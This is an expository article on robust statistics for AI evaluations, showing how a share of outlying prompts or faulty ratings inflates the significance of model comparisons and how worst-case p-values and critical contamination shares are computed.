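# How p-values degrade when a share of evaluation prompts are outliers

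## What an evaluation's p-value assumes

A p-value is the probability, under a stated set of assumptions, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. In AI evaluation, it usually accompanies a finding that one model scored higher than another on a set of prompts. A small p-value is customarily taken as a reason to believe that the difference would persist on other prompts of the same kind. The standard calculation treats every prompt, and every rating of an answer, as an independent draw from a single distribution. Real prompt sets contain broken questions, off-topic questions and careless ratings, and a modest share of such outliers can make a small p-value nearly worthless as evidence. Robust statistics, which studies data that partly violate a method's assumptions, offers a way to account for them. An analyst assumes an upper limit on the share of outliers, calculates the largest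 p-value the data could have under that limit, and finds the share at which the conclusion no longer holds.

Suppose two language models, A and B, answer the same 1,000 prompts. For each prompt, a human rater reads both answers and picks the better one, with no ties allowed. Model A wins 560 times. The people running the evaluation want to know which model does better across a wider body of requests, such as the coding questions customers will send next year. The target distribution, P, is the distribution of those requests together with their ratings. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) bases the usual analysis on this idea by treating an evaluation's questions as a random sample from an unseen "super-population" of questions.

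The null hypothesis is the claim that the analyst tries to refute, in this case that A's win rate on P is at most one half. The hypothesis is one-sided, because only a high count of wins for A tells against it. A win rate of exactly one half is the hardest case to refute, so the calculation uses that value. The number of wins then follows a binomial distribution with mean 500 and standard deviation √(1,000 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 15.8, and the observed count lies

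z = (560 − 500) / 15.8 ≈ 3.8

standard deviations above the mean. A normal distribution has a probability of about 0.00007 beyond that point, which is the one-sided p-value. (The exact binomial sum is about 0.00008.)

The analyst compares the p-value with a significance level, α, which the analyst should choose before collecting the data and which is usually 0.05. Rejecting a true null hypothesis is a type I error, and if all the assumptions hold, its probability is at most α. With 1,000 prompts and α = 0.05, the analyst rejects the null hypothesis if A wins at least 527. Power is the probability of rejecting the null hypothesis when it is false, and it depends on how far the hypothesis is from the truth. If A's real win rate is 55%, the power is about 93%; if it is 52%, the power is about 34%. With only 100 prompts and a real win rate of 55%, the power is about 24%.

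*Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) argues that a p-value tests every assumption in its calculation at once, although textbooks often describe it as a test of the null hypothesis alone. A p-value of 0.00007 means that 560 wins would be very unusual if A were no better than B, the prompts came from P, the ratings were independent, and nobody had picked this comparison for its striking result. At least one of these assumptions is probably false, but we can't tell which from the p-value.

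### Independent and identically distributed draws

The main assumption is that the prompts and their ratings are independent and identically distributed, or "i.i.d." "Identically distributed" means that every prompt is drawn from the same distribution, and the p-value bears on the question only if that distribution is P. It also means that every rating comes from the process the evaluators intended, such as attentive raters applying an agreed standard. "Independent" means that, once the overall win rate is known, the outcome on one prompt doesn't help predict the outcome on another.

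None of this requires prompts to be equally hard. Let w(x) be the probability that A wins on prompt x, taken over fresh answers from both models and fresh raters. It may be 0.9 for one prompt and 0.2 for the next. If w̄ is the average over P, the variance of a single outcome splits in two:

w̄(1 − w̄) = Var[w(x)] + E[w(x)(1 − w(x))]

In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) calls the variance between prompts "data noise" and the variance within a prompt "prediction noise", which here includes disagreement between raters. If w(x) is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, as in Miller's example for question scores, data noise contributes 1/12 and prediction noise 1/6. They add up to 1/4, the 0.5 × 0.5 in the calculation above. One rating for each of 1,000 independently drawn prompts therefore already captures both kinds of noise.

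Data noise can be ignored if the claim concerns only the 1,000 prompts tested. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. NIST, the US standards agency that published the work, says in its notice *New Report* that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

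Few evaluations sample their prompts at random. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced language model benchmarks and found that 17.1% used random sampling, alone or with other methods. Sets of prompts that were written, scraped or reused usually include some that are off target, such as a request for a poem among coding questions. A whole set can also be off target. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) points out that new real-world prompts need not come from the simple distribution behind the standard safety benchmarks, so the true uncertainty is probably much larger than the computed one.

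A prompt can also be on target and still yield a score that does not come from P. Many evaluations score answers against a key, which may be wrong. *HLE-Verified* (2026) checked and revised the items in *Humanity's Last Exam*, a benchmark of very hard academic questions. The accuracy of eight leading models rose by 7 to 10 percentage points on average, and by 30 to 40 points on the items whose problem or answer had been wrong. A single check may miss some faults. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes 16 more invalid questions in two benchmarks that an earlier team had already cleaned. It sorts such faults into ambiguous questions, wrong keys and grading errors, such as accepting "4" but rejecting "4.00". A prompt with any of these faults is an outlying prompt, meaning one whose score does not come from the target distribution, whatever the reason.

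The comparison of A and B uses raters' choices in place of an answer key, and those choices can be wrong just as a key can. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) traces some bad benchmark labels to mistakes in the original human preference data, which later benchmarks copied. It also lists pairs of answers so close in quality that neither is consistently better. Such pairs are not necessarily outliers, because if customers' requests often produce near-equal answers, the pairs belong to P and a rating that could go either way records them accurately.

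The effect of careless raters depends on how they choose. If A's real win rate is 55% and raters choose at random on a fifth of the prompts, the expected win rate falls to 54% and the power falls from 93% to about 80%. A real difference becomes harder to detect, but the risk of a type I error does not change. A rater who skims and picks the longer answer does more damage if A tends to write longer answers, because A then wins some comparisons on length rather than quality.

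Independence fails when outcomes share a cause. If one rater who likes bullet points judges 100 of the 1,000 prompts, that preference will tend to push those 100 outcomes in the same direction. Prompts can also be related, as when several questions are about one passage or one question is asked in ten languages. In *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks*, Siska, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024) found that model performance is correlated across the prompts of major benchmarks, partly because some prompts are similar in meaning. They also showed that accounting for these correlations can change the ranking of models.

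### Bias and understated error

Outliers make p-values too small by moving the estimate away from the truth. Dependence also makes them too small, but it leaves the estimate centred on the truth and makes its standard error, the typical distance between estimate and truth, look smaller than it is.

If A and B are equally good on P, but each prompt has a 5% chance of being an outlier on which A always wins, A's expected win rate is 0.95 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 1 = 52.5%. As prompts are added, the estimate converges on 52.5% instead of the correct 50%. If there are no outliers but every prompt appears twice, with the same outcome each time, the expected win rate is the correct 50%. However, a set of 1,000 prompts then contains only 500 independent outcomes, so the standard deviation of the win count is 22.4 instead of 15.8. The table gives the probability that the ordinary test, at a significance level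 of 0.05, declares A the better model when the two are equal on P.

| Number of prompts | Independent draws from P | 5% chance of an outlier that A wins | Every prompt appears twice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 5% | 46% | 11% |
| 4,000 | 5% | 93% | 12% |
| 10,000 | 5% | over 99.9% | 12% |

A larger sample does not fix the problem caused by duplicated prompts, and it worsens the one caused by outliers. As the standard error shrinks, a bias of 2.5 points is more likely to be mistaken for a real effect.

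To correct for dependence, the analyst needs a larger standard error, which can be estimated from the data if they record which prompts or ratings belong together. Miller's clustered standard errors do this for related questions, and on one reading-comprehension test they were about three times as large as the naive ones. In the running example, if the 1,000 prompts were 500 duplicated pairs, z would fall from 3.8 to 2.7 and the p-value would rise to about 0.004. The analyst usually can't correct for outliers from the list of wins and losses alone, because a true win rate of 52.5% produces the same pattern of wins as an even contest with 5% of the prompts rigged. The analyst has to read the prompts and check the ratings, or assume a limit on the share of outliers and calculate the largest effect they could have on the result.

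Raters' preferences can cause either dependence or bias. If tastes vary but balance out across the recruitment pool, scores that share a rater are dependent. If nearly everyone in the pool prefers long answers and the evaluation is meant to measure correctness, the scores are biased, and recruiting more raters from the same pool will not reduce that bias.

### Contamination and leakage

Robust statistics has an established word for the presence of outliers, and the word is unfortunately taken. In Lerasle (2019), in *Selected topics on robust statistical learning theory*, as in the literature since Peter Huber's work in the 1960s, contamination means that most of a sample comes from a distribution of "inliers", about which the statistician makes assumptions, while a small share comes from a distribution of outliers about which the statistician assumes next to nothing. (Several precise versions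 of this idea exist, and they differ in how much freedom the outliers have.)

People who evaluate language models generally use "contamination" to mean that test questions, or text close to them, were in the model's training data. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of governments, uses the word this way when it warns that systems trained on a benchmark's contents may score higher than they would on unseen data. "Leakage" is a clearer name for that problem, and leaves "contamination" free for the statistical one.

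Leakage can cause contamination. If 30 of the 1,000 prompts were in A's training data, along with good answers, A's wins on them are poor evidence of how it would do on fresh requests from P, so they are outlying prompts. *BenchMarker* (2026), an audit of multiple-choice benchmarks, found that leaked items tended to be easier for models and badly written ones harder, so the two faults can push a score in opposite directions. Most causes of outliers, such as wrong answer keys and inattentive raters, don't involve leakage, so a search of the training data would not find them.

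### Error bars in current practice

Most published evaluations report no uncertainty. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmark papers from conferences between 2018 and 2024, and found that 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, writes that reporting a single accuracy figure per model is still the dominant practice. He reanalysed a public ranking of nine models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with 14,042 questions. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not statistically significant after he corrected for the 36 pairwise comparisons among the nine models. He had only total scores, and with question-by-question data he could have found fewer non-significant gaps. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, notes that Weave and promptfoo, two widely available evaluation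 tools, offered no measure of uncertainty at the time of writing.

Some large developers report error bars. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one accuracy score as slightly below the previous model's but "within error bars". *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* criticizes the bars in laboratories' charts, which commonly show one standard error on each side and which readers take for confidence intervals. For A's win rate of 56%, one standard error is ±1.6 points, while a 95% confidence interval is ±3.1 points. Other error bars leave out part of the noise. Wang observes that the spread across repeated runs of the same questions measures only prediction noise, not the variation from which questions are in the set.

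The normal approximation behind z works well with 1,000 prompts, but Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, argue against relying on it below a few hundred. Safety evaluations are often that small. Beyer and colleagues report that the usual jailbreak datasets, which test whether a model resists attempts to extract harmful answers, contain 100 to 500 prompts. They calculate that an attack that succeeds on 75 of 150 prompts could have a true success rate anywhere from about 42% to 58%.

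Many evaluators replace human raters with a language model, which makes ratings cheaper but can bias all of them. Arawjo's simulations show that significance tests on raw scores from such judges produce too many false positives. For many numerical measures of agreement, this risk is highest when the judge and humans agree almost perfectly. Arawjo proposes having people rate a subset, using their ratings to estimate the judge's bias, and correcting the result.

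According to Arawjo, draft guidelines from Canada's AI safety institute and from NIST call for confidence intervals, and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends a power analysis and, where possible, inspecting test items by hand. Inspection can catch a broken prompt, but a confidence interval can't, because it is calculated only from the scores. Given the same scores, the 95% interval for A's win rate is 52.9% to 59.1% whether none of the 1,000 prompts is broken or 50 of them are.

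## Deciding what the contamination share means

The contamination share, ε, is the assumed upper limit on the share of outliers. A limit of "5% outliers" is ambiguous without a contamination model, which is a rule for how outliers enter the data. If A and B are equally good on P, outliers can raise A's expected win rate to 52.5% under one common model and to 55% under another. The share also depends on P, because a prompt can only be an outlier relative to some target.

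### Outliers that arrive at random

In Huber's mixture, the most popular model, every prompt and its rating come from the distribution

(1 − ε)P + εR,

where R can be any distribution at all. An imaginary biased coin decides, with probability ε, that a prompt comes from R, and otherwise the prompt comes from P. This is a fair description of a sample from a large pool in which 5% of the questions are about the wrong subject. If A's win rate is θ on P and r on R, its expected win rate in the sample is (1 − ε)θ + εr. For an even contest, the most misleading outliers are ones that A always wins, and a 5% share of them raises its expected win rate to 52.5%.

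If each prompt has an independent probability ε of being an outlier, the number of outliers varies from sample to sample. With 1,000 prompts and ε = 5%, the number averages 50 and falls between 37 and 64 in about 95% of samples. With 100 prompts, the range is 1 to 10, so a small sample can contain twice the assumed share.

Some errors depend on the true outcome, which the mixture's coin ignores. Suppose a faulty rating tool records one in ten of A's losses as wins. If A really wins half the time, the fault changes 5% of all ratings and raises A's expected win rate to 55%. Total variation contamination covers errors like this. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between their probabilities for the same event,

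d(P, P′) = max |P(E) − P′(E)| over all events E,

and the model lets each sample come from any P′ within distance ε of P. Equivalently, something alters clean draws from P with an overall probability of at most ε, and it may take the draw into account when it does so. In an even contest, a 5% share does twice as much damage here as in the mixture. Half of the mixture's outliers take the place of prompts that A would have won anyway.

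Samples can also go missing. Raters may skip long answers, or a script may drop prompts on which a model timed out. Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing*, study this as subtractive contamination, which requires

P′(x) ≤ (1 + ε)P(x) for every possible outcome x.

They show that this is the same as discarding up to ε/(1 + ε) of the draws, where the choice of what to discard depends on the draw. For ε = 5%, that is about 4.8% of draws. If the contest is even and every discarded draw is a loss for A, A's expected win rate among the rest is 0.5/0.952 = 52.5%.

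The table gives the range of expected rates in the sample when the true rate on P is θ and ε = 5%. Negative values count as zero. The 1% column could describe how often a model gives dangerous answers.

| Contamination model | Lowest and highest expected rate | θ = 50% | θ = 1% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mixture | (1 − ε)θ to (1 − ε)θ + ε | 47.5% to 52.5% | 0.95% to 5.95% |
| Subtractive | θ − ε(1 − θ) to (1 + ε)θ | 47.5% to 52.5% | 0% to 1.05% |
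| Total variation | θ − ε to θ + ε | 45% to 55% | 0% to 6% |

For rare events, the models also differ in which failures they cover. Suppose 1% of answers are dangerous. A mixture with a 5% share of outliers can't hide them, because the other 95% of prompts still come from P and reveal dangerous answers at the usual rate. A grader that overlooks every dangerous answer changes only 1% of the scores, so total variation contamination with ε = 1% covers this failure, but no mixture with a share below 100% does. Vallinayagam and colleagues prove that the total variation model always includes the mixture and subtractive models at the same ε, and that no other inclusion holds in general, even if one multiplies ε by a constant.

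### A fixed number of outliers

The mixture model suits a limit on the share of outliers in the pool from which the prompts are drawn. If the limit applies to the 1,000 prompts in the evaluation, the natural assumption is that at most m of them are outliers, so a 5% share gives m = 50.

Bateni and Dalalyan (2019), in *Confidence regions and minimax rates in outlier-robust estimation on the probability simplex*, describe several such models. In the most restrictive, the m outliers are independent draws from a single distribution. In "oblivious" contamination, the outliers may depend on one another, and whoever chooses them may know P but does not adjust them to the clean data. For example, a contractor might pad the set with 50 near-copies of one question before anyone has collected the other 950. If A wins all 50 and the contest is otherwise even, its expected number of wins is 950 × 0.5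 + 50 = 525, the same as for the mixture.

In replacement contamination, an adversary sees the whole clean sample and then changes up to m of its n values. The adversary can turn 50 of A's losses into wins, which raises the expected number of wins from 500 to 550. If A has 560 wins after the changes, the clean sample may have had anywhere from 510 to 610. Lerasle calls outliers that depend on the data in this way "aggressive", but they can arise without malice. A colleague who double-checks ratings only where A lost and corrects some in A's favour has the same effect. Bateni and Dalalyan's example is an election in which some constituencies report rigged counts.

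Bateni and Dalalyan also bound the error under a random number of outliers using the error under a fixed number. An estimator's worst-case average error under a mixture with share ε is at most its worst-case error with a fixed share of 2ε, plus a term proportional to e^(−nε/3), where n is the number of prompts. The extra term covers the chance that the random draw produces more than twice the expected number of outliers. With ε = 5%, the exponential is negligible for 1,000 prompts (about 0.00000006) but about 0.19 for 100 prompts, so the distinction between random and fixed numbers of outliers matters for small evaluations.

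### How much the choice of model matters

Vallinayagam and colleagues compare the models by the sample size that each requires. They consider a test that has to decide which of two fully specified distributions produced the data. The required size is the smallest n at which some test keeps the worst-case probabilities of its two possible mistakes to a total of at most 1/10. For the mixture and total variation models, they prove that

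n_mix(ε) ≲ n_TV(ε) ≲ n_mix(2ε),

where ≲ means "at most a constant multiple of", and the constant is the same for all distributions and all ε that the theorem covers. The factor of 2 is the best possible. The subtractive model agrees with the mixture after an increase in ε of any small fixed percentage, and with total variation after slightly more than a doubling.

In the running example, the test might have to distinguish a win rate of 50% on P from one of 56%. Under the mixture with ε = 5%, outliers can raise 50% to 52.5% and lower 56% to 53.2%, so the test has to detect a gap of 0.7 points instead of 6. The table uses the normal approximation to estimate the sample sizes that keep each error probability to 5%.

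| ε | Mixture with share ε | Total variation with share ε | Total variation with share ε/2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 750 | 750 | 750 |
| 1.5% | 1,400 | 3,000 | 1,300 |
| 4% | 8,700 | impossible | 6,700 |
| 5% | 55,000 | impossible | 27,000 |
| 6% | impossible | impossible | impossible |

"Impossible" means that outliers can make the two win rates look identical, so no amount of data would separate them. The theorem covers only shares up to a quarter of the total variation distance between the two hypotheses, or 1.5% here. In the 1.5% row, the mixture and half-share total variation columns nearly match, and they stay within a factor of about two of each other until both reach the limit.

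Vallinayagam and colleagues show that, up to constants, letting an adversary see the data affects the required sample size no more than a small percentage increase in ε would. This may be because seeing the data removes the randomness in the number of changes without making each change more harmful. In the example with ε = 5%, total variation contamination can turn an average of 50 losses into wins, give or take about 7, while an adversary who sees the data can turn exactly 50.

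The value of ε is a more delicate matter. In the table, the required sample grows more than sixfold between 4% and 5%, because 5% is close to the limit of what any test can do. Vallinayagam and colleagues construct a case in which similar jumps occur well short of that limit. One hypothesis gives three outcomes the probabilities ½ − 10ε, ½ + 8ε and 2ε, and the other gives them ½, ½ and 0. The third outcome is a telltale sign, since it never occurs under the second hypothesis. Total variation contamination with share ε can make it equally common under both, and the test must then rely on the other two outcomes, which takes a sample of order 1/ε². A mixture with the same share leaves part of the sign intact, and a sample of order 1/ε is enough. For ε = 1%, those orders are 10,000 and 100. Even within the total variation model, a share slightly below ε leaves some of the sign and can greatly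 reduce the sample required. (The converse danger, that a test tuned to too small an ε may fail completely, bears on the choice of test.)

An analyst should name the contamination model along with the share, and convert the share when moving from one model to another. Knowing that the models agree up to a constant isn't precise enough to calculate a p-value, so an analyst with 560 wins in 1,000 still has to choose a model.

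### What the observed scores say about the target

The calculations so far start from a known win rate on P and predict the sample, but an analyst has the sample and wants to learn about P. The economists Joel Horowitz and Charles Manski studied this reverse problem in 1995, and Molinari's *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) summarizes their approach. Classical robust statistics looks, before the data are collected, for estimators that errors will not greatly affect. Horowitz and Manski asked what a researcher can still learn about a population from flawed data already collected. They showed that although an ordinary average is not a robust estimator, the data still put bounds on the true mean as long as the probability of contamination is below one.

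Their bounds depend on whether the data are "contaminated", meaning that errors are independent of the true values, or "corrupted", meaning that errors may depend on them. A server fault that overwrites a random 5% of ratings contaminates the data. Raters who misread the screen more often when A has lost corrupt it. For win rates, contaminated data correspond to the mixture and corrupted data to total variation contamination.

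Suppose A's observed win rate is q = 56% and that the sample is large enough to ignore sampling error. Under contamination, q = (1 − ε)θ + εr, which rearranges to

θ = (q − εr)/(1 − ε).

The outliers' win rate r is unknown but lies between 0 and 1. With ε = 5%, θ therefore lies between 0.51/0.95 = 53.7% (if r = 1) and 0.56/0.95 = 58.9% (if r = 0). If the data are instead corrupted, up to 5% of all ratings could be false wins or false losses, so θ lies between q − ε = 51% and q + ε = 61%.

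The same reasoning works for scores on a scale. Suppose ratings from 1 to 5 have shares of 10%, 20%, 30%, 25% and 15%, which average 3.15. For contaminated data with ε = 5%, the analyst removes the highest 5% of scores and averages the rest to get a lower bound of 3.05, then removes the lowest 5% instead to get an upper bound of 3.26. For corrupted data, the true scores behind the removed ones could be anywhere from 1 to 5, so the analyst fills them in with 1s for the lower bound and 5s for the upper bound, which widens the bounds to 2.95 and 3.35. On a scale with no limits, such as the cost of completing a task, contaminated data still give finite bounds, but corrupted data may not.

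An analyst can also fix a claim and look for the weakest assumptions that support it, as Masten and Poirier (2019) describe in *Inference on Breakdown Frontiers*. For a single assumption, Horowitz and Manski called the result the identification breakdown point. With an unlimited sample, the claim that A wins more than half the time on P holds for any ε below 12% if the data are contaminated, since (0.56 − 0.12)/(1 − 0.12) = 0.5, and for any ε below 6% if they are corrupted. The critical share ε*, at which the worst-case p-value exceeds the significance level, is smaller because it also allows for chance variation in a finite sample.

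### Why the sample cannot supply the share

It would be convenient to estimate ε from the scores. Chen, Gao and Ren (2015), in *A General Decision Theory for Huber's ε-Contamination Model*, note that this is impossible when the outlier distribution is unspecified. The reason takes only a line of algebra. Suppose the data come from F = (1 − ε)P + εR, and choose any larger share ε′. Now define a new outlier distribution,

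R′ = [(ε′ − ε)P + εR]/ε′.

Substituting R′ gives (1 − ε′)P + ε′R′ = F, the same distribution of data. If the original share is 5% and the new one is 20%, a quarter of the new outliers are the old ones, and the rest are drawn from P. Collecting more data gives a more precise estimate of F, but F is equally compatible with both shares. The sample therefore can't give an upper limit on ε, even if P is known.

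Even if lookalikes are harmless, the sample can't show an upper limit on the share of outliers that distort the result. An even contest with 12% of the prompts rigged for A produces the same 56% win rate as a real advantage. An analyst who knew that the contest was even could conclude that ε was at least 12%, but the win rate on P is what the evaluation is meant to find.

The limit must therefore come from outside the scores, usually from an audit of the prompts and their ratings. An analyst without an audit can leave ε unspecified and report the critical share, so readers can judge whether that many outliers are plausible.

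### Whether strange prompts are outliers

A practitioner may object that the prompts treated as outliers are part of ordinary use. Real users send garbled questions, paste in the wrong file, contradict themselves and ask a coding assistant for poems, and a model that copes badly with such requests is a worse product. If an analyst treats these requests as contamination, the evaluation describes an imaginary population of users who never send them.

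This is a good argument for a particular choice of P, and it may well be right. But ε has a value only once someone has stated P, so the argument doesn't show that ε is meaningless. In Lerasle's description of Huber's model, outliers are data that "may have nothing to do with the learning task", so the task has to be defined before any data can count as outliers. Bateni and Dalalyan likewise treat some feature of P as the quantity of interest, and both ε and the outlier distribution as nuisances. Neither account considers how odd a prompt looks.

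Suppose 50 of the 1,000 prompts are off topic, such as a request for a poem about a cat. A wins 45 of these and 515 of the 950 coding questions, for the same total of 560 as before. If P is the distribution of coding questions that customers will send next year, the off-topic prompts are outliers. They alone make up 5% of the sample, and A's win rate on the rest is 54.2%. If P is the distribution of all requests that customers will send, the off-topic prompts belong to it. As long as about 5% of real requests are off topic, these prompts add nothing to ε, and the relevant win rate is 56%.

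If 20% of real requests are off topic, the sample has too few poems, and the best estimate of A's win rate on P is 0.8 × 54.2% + 0.2 × 90% = 61.4%. The shortfall also counts as contamination, and its size depends heavily on the model. In total variation the share is 15%, which is 20% minus 5%. In the subtractive model it is about 19%, equivalent to discarding 16% of all draws. In the mixture model it is 75%, because a mixture can't remove prompts and can lower the share of poems only by drawing three quarters of the sample from a distribution of only coding questions. An analyst who worries mainly about missing kinds of prompts should therefore avoid stating the limit as a mixture share. When the missing kind is recognizable and its real frequency is known, reweighting the results, as in the 61.4% estimate, is better than any allowance for contamination.

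Some prompts are still outliers under the wider target. P covers ratings as well as prompts, so a poem request whose rater never read the answers is an outlier under both targets. A leaked coding question is also an outlier under both. Other cases need a written rule. For example, a customer who types "fix this" but forgets to attach the code has made a real coding request with nothing to fix. An evaluation of coding skill might exclude it, while an evaluation of helpfulness might include it to see which model asks for the missing code. If the definition of P leaves such a case unclear, counting it as an outlier is cautious because doing so can only increase ε.

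The people running the evaluation should settle these rules before they see the results. Someone who decides afterwards which prompts are "not really coding questions" already knows which model won each one. Deleting 50 of A's 440 losses would raise its win rate from 56% to 58.9%, and each deletion might seem reasonable on its own.

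## Computing the worst-case p-value for a comparison of two models

The p-value of 0.00008 for A's 560 wins assumes that none of the 1,000 prompts is an outlier. The worst-case p-value, p_ε, is the largest p-value the same data could have if the share of outliers is at most ε. For win rates, the analyst can calculate p_ε exactly by replacing the win rate of one half in the ordinary binomial calculation with the highest win rate that outliers could produce when A is no better than B.

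### From the null hypothesis to a binomial tail

Under the null hypothesis, A's win rate on P is some θ of at most one half. In the mixture model, A wins a randomly drawn prompt with probability (1 − ε)θ + εr, where r is its win rate on outliers. This is largest when θ = 1/2 and r = 1, which gives

(1 − ε)/2 + ε = (1 + ε)/2.

That limit applies to one prompt, and the p-value depends on the total over n prompts. To get from one to the other, imagine giving each prompt a random number between 0 and 1 and counting a win for A whenever the number falls below A's probability of winning. Raising that probability to (1 + ε)/2 can turn losses into wins but never the reverse. A total of x or more wins is therefore at least as likely at (1 + ε)/2 as at any lower probability. (This is a coupling argument, of the kind that Vallinayagam and colleagues use to extend their worst cases from one sample to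 many.) So

p_ε = P(Bin(n, (1 + ε)/2) ≥ x),

where Bin(n, q) is the number of wins in n independent prompts that A wins with probability q each. The bound can't be improved, because outliers that A always wins attain it. In a spreadsheet, `1-BINOM.DIST(559,1000,0.525,TRUE)` gives the value for 560 wins and ε = 5%.

*Robust Nonparametric Inference for the Median* (Yohai and Zamar, 2004) proves the two-sided version of this result for the sign test, which checks a claim about a median by counting how many observations lie above the claimed value. Counting A's wins is a sign test on the difference in quality between the two answers. The worst case depends only on n, x and ε, so the analyst doesn't need to assume anything about the size of those differences.

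A two-sided test, which can detect a difference in either direction, adds the probability of n − x wins or fewer. Without outliers, this doubles the p-value from 0.00008 to 0.00017. With ε = 5%, the one-sided and two-sided p-values are both 0.014, because outliers that raise A's win count make a very low count even less likely.

The other contamination models need only small changes to the formula.

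| Contamination model | Worst-case p-value for x wins in n prompts |
| --- | --- |
| Mixture or subtractive, share ε | P(Bin(n, (1 + ε)/2) ≥ x) |
| Total variation, share ε | P(Bin(n, 1/2 + ε) ≥ x) |
| m outliers placed blindly | P(Bin(n − m, 1/2) ≥ x − m) |
| Replacement of m values | P(Bin(n, 1/2) ≥ x − m) |

Someone who places m outliers without seeing the data can add at most m certain wins for A, so the other n − m prompts must supply the remaining x − m. The worst-case p-value is then the ordinary p-value computed after deleting m of A's wins. Under replacement, the clean sample may have had as few as x − m wins out of n, so the worst-case p-value is the ordinary p-value computed after turning m of A's wins into losses.

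All these formulas assume that the evaluators fixed n in advance. If they watch the results and stop when A is far enough ahead, p_ε is too small for the same reason that an ordinary p-value would be. *Huber-robust likelihood ratio tests for composite nulls and alternatives* (2024) constructs tests that allow for total variation contamination and stay valid no matter when the evaluators stop.

### 560 wins out of 1,000

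The table gives exact binomial values for the running example. The last row is the critical share ε* at a significance level of 0.05.

| Share of outliers | Mixture | m placed blindly | Total variation | m replaced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0.00008 | 0.00008 | 0.00008 | 0.00008 |
| 1% (m = 10) | 0.00028 | 0.00026 | 0.00086 | 0.00087 |
| 2% (m = 20) | 0.00086 | 0.00078 | 0.0062 | 0.0062 |
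| 3% (m = 30) | 0.0024 | 0.0021 | 0.031 | 0.031 |
| 4% (m = 40) | 0.0062 | 0.0054 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 5% (m = 50) | 0.014 | 0.013 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| 6% (m = 60) | 0.031 | 0.027 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| 7% (m = 70) | 0.060 | 0.054 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Critical share | 6.7% | 6.9% | 3.4% | 3.4% |

A 5% mixture share multiplies the p-value by about 170, but the result is still significant at the 0.05 level. If up to 5% of the ratings could be wrong in A's favour, however, the p-value is 0.27 and the evaluation gives little reason to prefer A. Blind placement gives only slightly smaller p-values than the mixture, because fixing the number of outliers removes a little random variation.

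Yohai and Zamar call the critical share the "contamination tolerance" of a result and define it, equivalently, as the largest share at which a test that allows for contamination still rejects the null hypothesis. A reader can accept that A is better on P only if they are confident that the mixture share is below 6.7%.

The critical share can be computed from an ordinary confidence limit. Let L be the exact one-sided 95% lower limit for A's win rate, which statistics packages usually list as Clopper-Pearson. (It is also the lower end of the two-sided 90% interval.) L is the win rate at which the probability of 560 or more wins is exactly 0.05, so the critical share is 2L − 1 in the mixture model and L − 1/2 in the total variation model. In the running example, L = 53.36%, so the critical shares are 6.7% and 3.4%.

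The same limit also gives a lower bound on A's win rate on P. If the mixture share is at most ε, this bound is (L − ε)/(1 − ε), which is 50.9% for ε = 5%. At this share, we can therefore still conclude that A is better, but not that A wins at least 52% of the time.

Anyone without software can check an entry using inequalities from Serov and Zubkov (2012), in *A full proof of universal inequalities for the distribution function*. Define

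H(u, q) = u ln(u/q) + (1 − u) ln((1 − u)/(1 − q)).

If (x − 1)/n is above q, then P(Bin(n, q) ≥ x) lies between 1 − Φ(√(2nH(x/n, q))) and 1 − Φ(√(2nH((x − 1)/n, q))), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. For 560 wins and q = 0.525, the bounds are 0.0132 and 0.0155, and the exact value is 0.0144.

### The √n rule

The normal approximation shows what drives these numbers. Let z₀ be the ordinary test statistic, (x − n/2)/(√n/2), which is 3.79 for 560 wins. Under a mixture with share ε, the worst-case mean rises from n/2 to n(1 + ε)/2, and the standard deviation becomes (√n/2)√(1 − ε²). The new statistic is

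z_ε = (z₀ − ε√n)/√(1 − ε²).

The denominator is 0.999 for ε = 5%, so for small shares the analyst can ignore it:

z_ε ≈ z₀ − ε√n.

With 1,000 prompts, √n is 31.6, and each percentage point of outliers costs about 0.32 standard errors. The rule gives p-values of about 0.0003 for a share of 1%, 0.0008 for 2% and 0.013 for 5%. Setting z_ε to 1.645, the cutoff for a one-sided p-value of 0.05, gives

ε* ≈ (z₀ − 1.645)/√n,

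or 6.8% for the running example. Under total variation contamination the loss is twice as large, 2ε√n, and the critical share is half as large.

With this rule, a reader can judge a published comparison from its z-score and number of prompts. For example, if a paper reports z = 2.5 on 2,500 prompts, the critical mixture share is about 0.855/50, or 1.7%.

### Scores on a scale

Many evaluations give each answer a score between limits a and b, such as 1 and 5, and test whether the average on P exceeds some value θ₀. A mixture can raise the expected score under the null hypothesis from θ₀ to at most (1 − ε)θ₀ + εb. This is a bias of ε(b − θ₀), and dividing it by the standard error, σ/√n, gives the loss:

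z_ε ≈ z₀ − ε√n(b − θ₀)/σ.

Here σ is the standard deviation of the scores. For wins and losses, b − θ₀ and σ are both one half, which recovers the loss of ε√n. Under total variation contamination, an error can turn the lowest score into the highest, so b − a replaces b − θ₀. Under both contamination models, the analyst can use the standard deviation of the observed scores, because those scores are still independent draws from a single distribution, the contaminated one.

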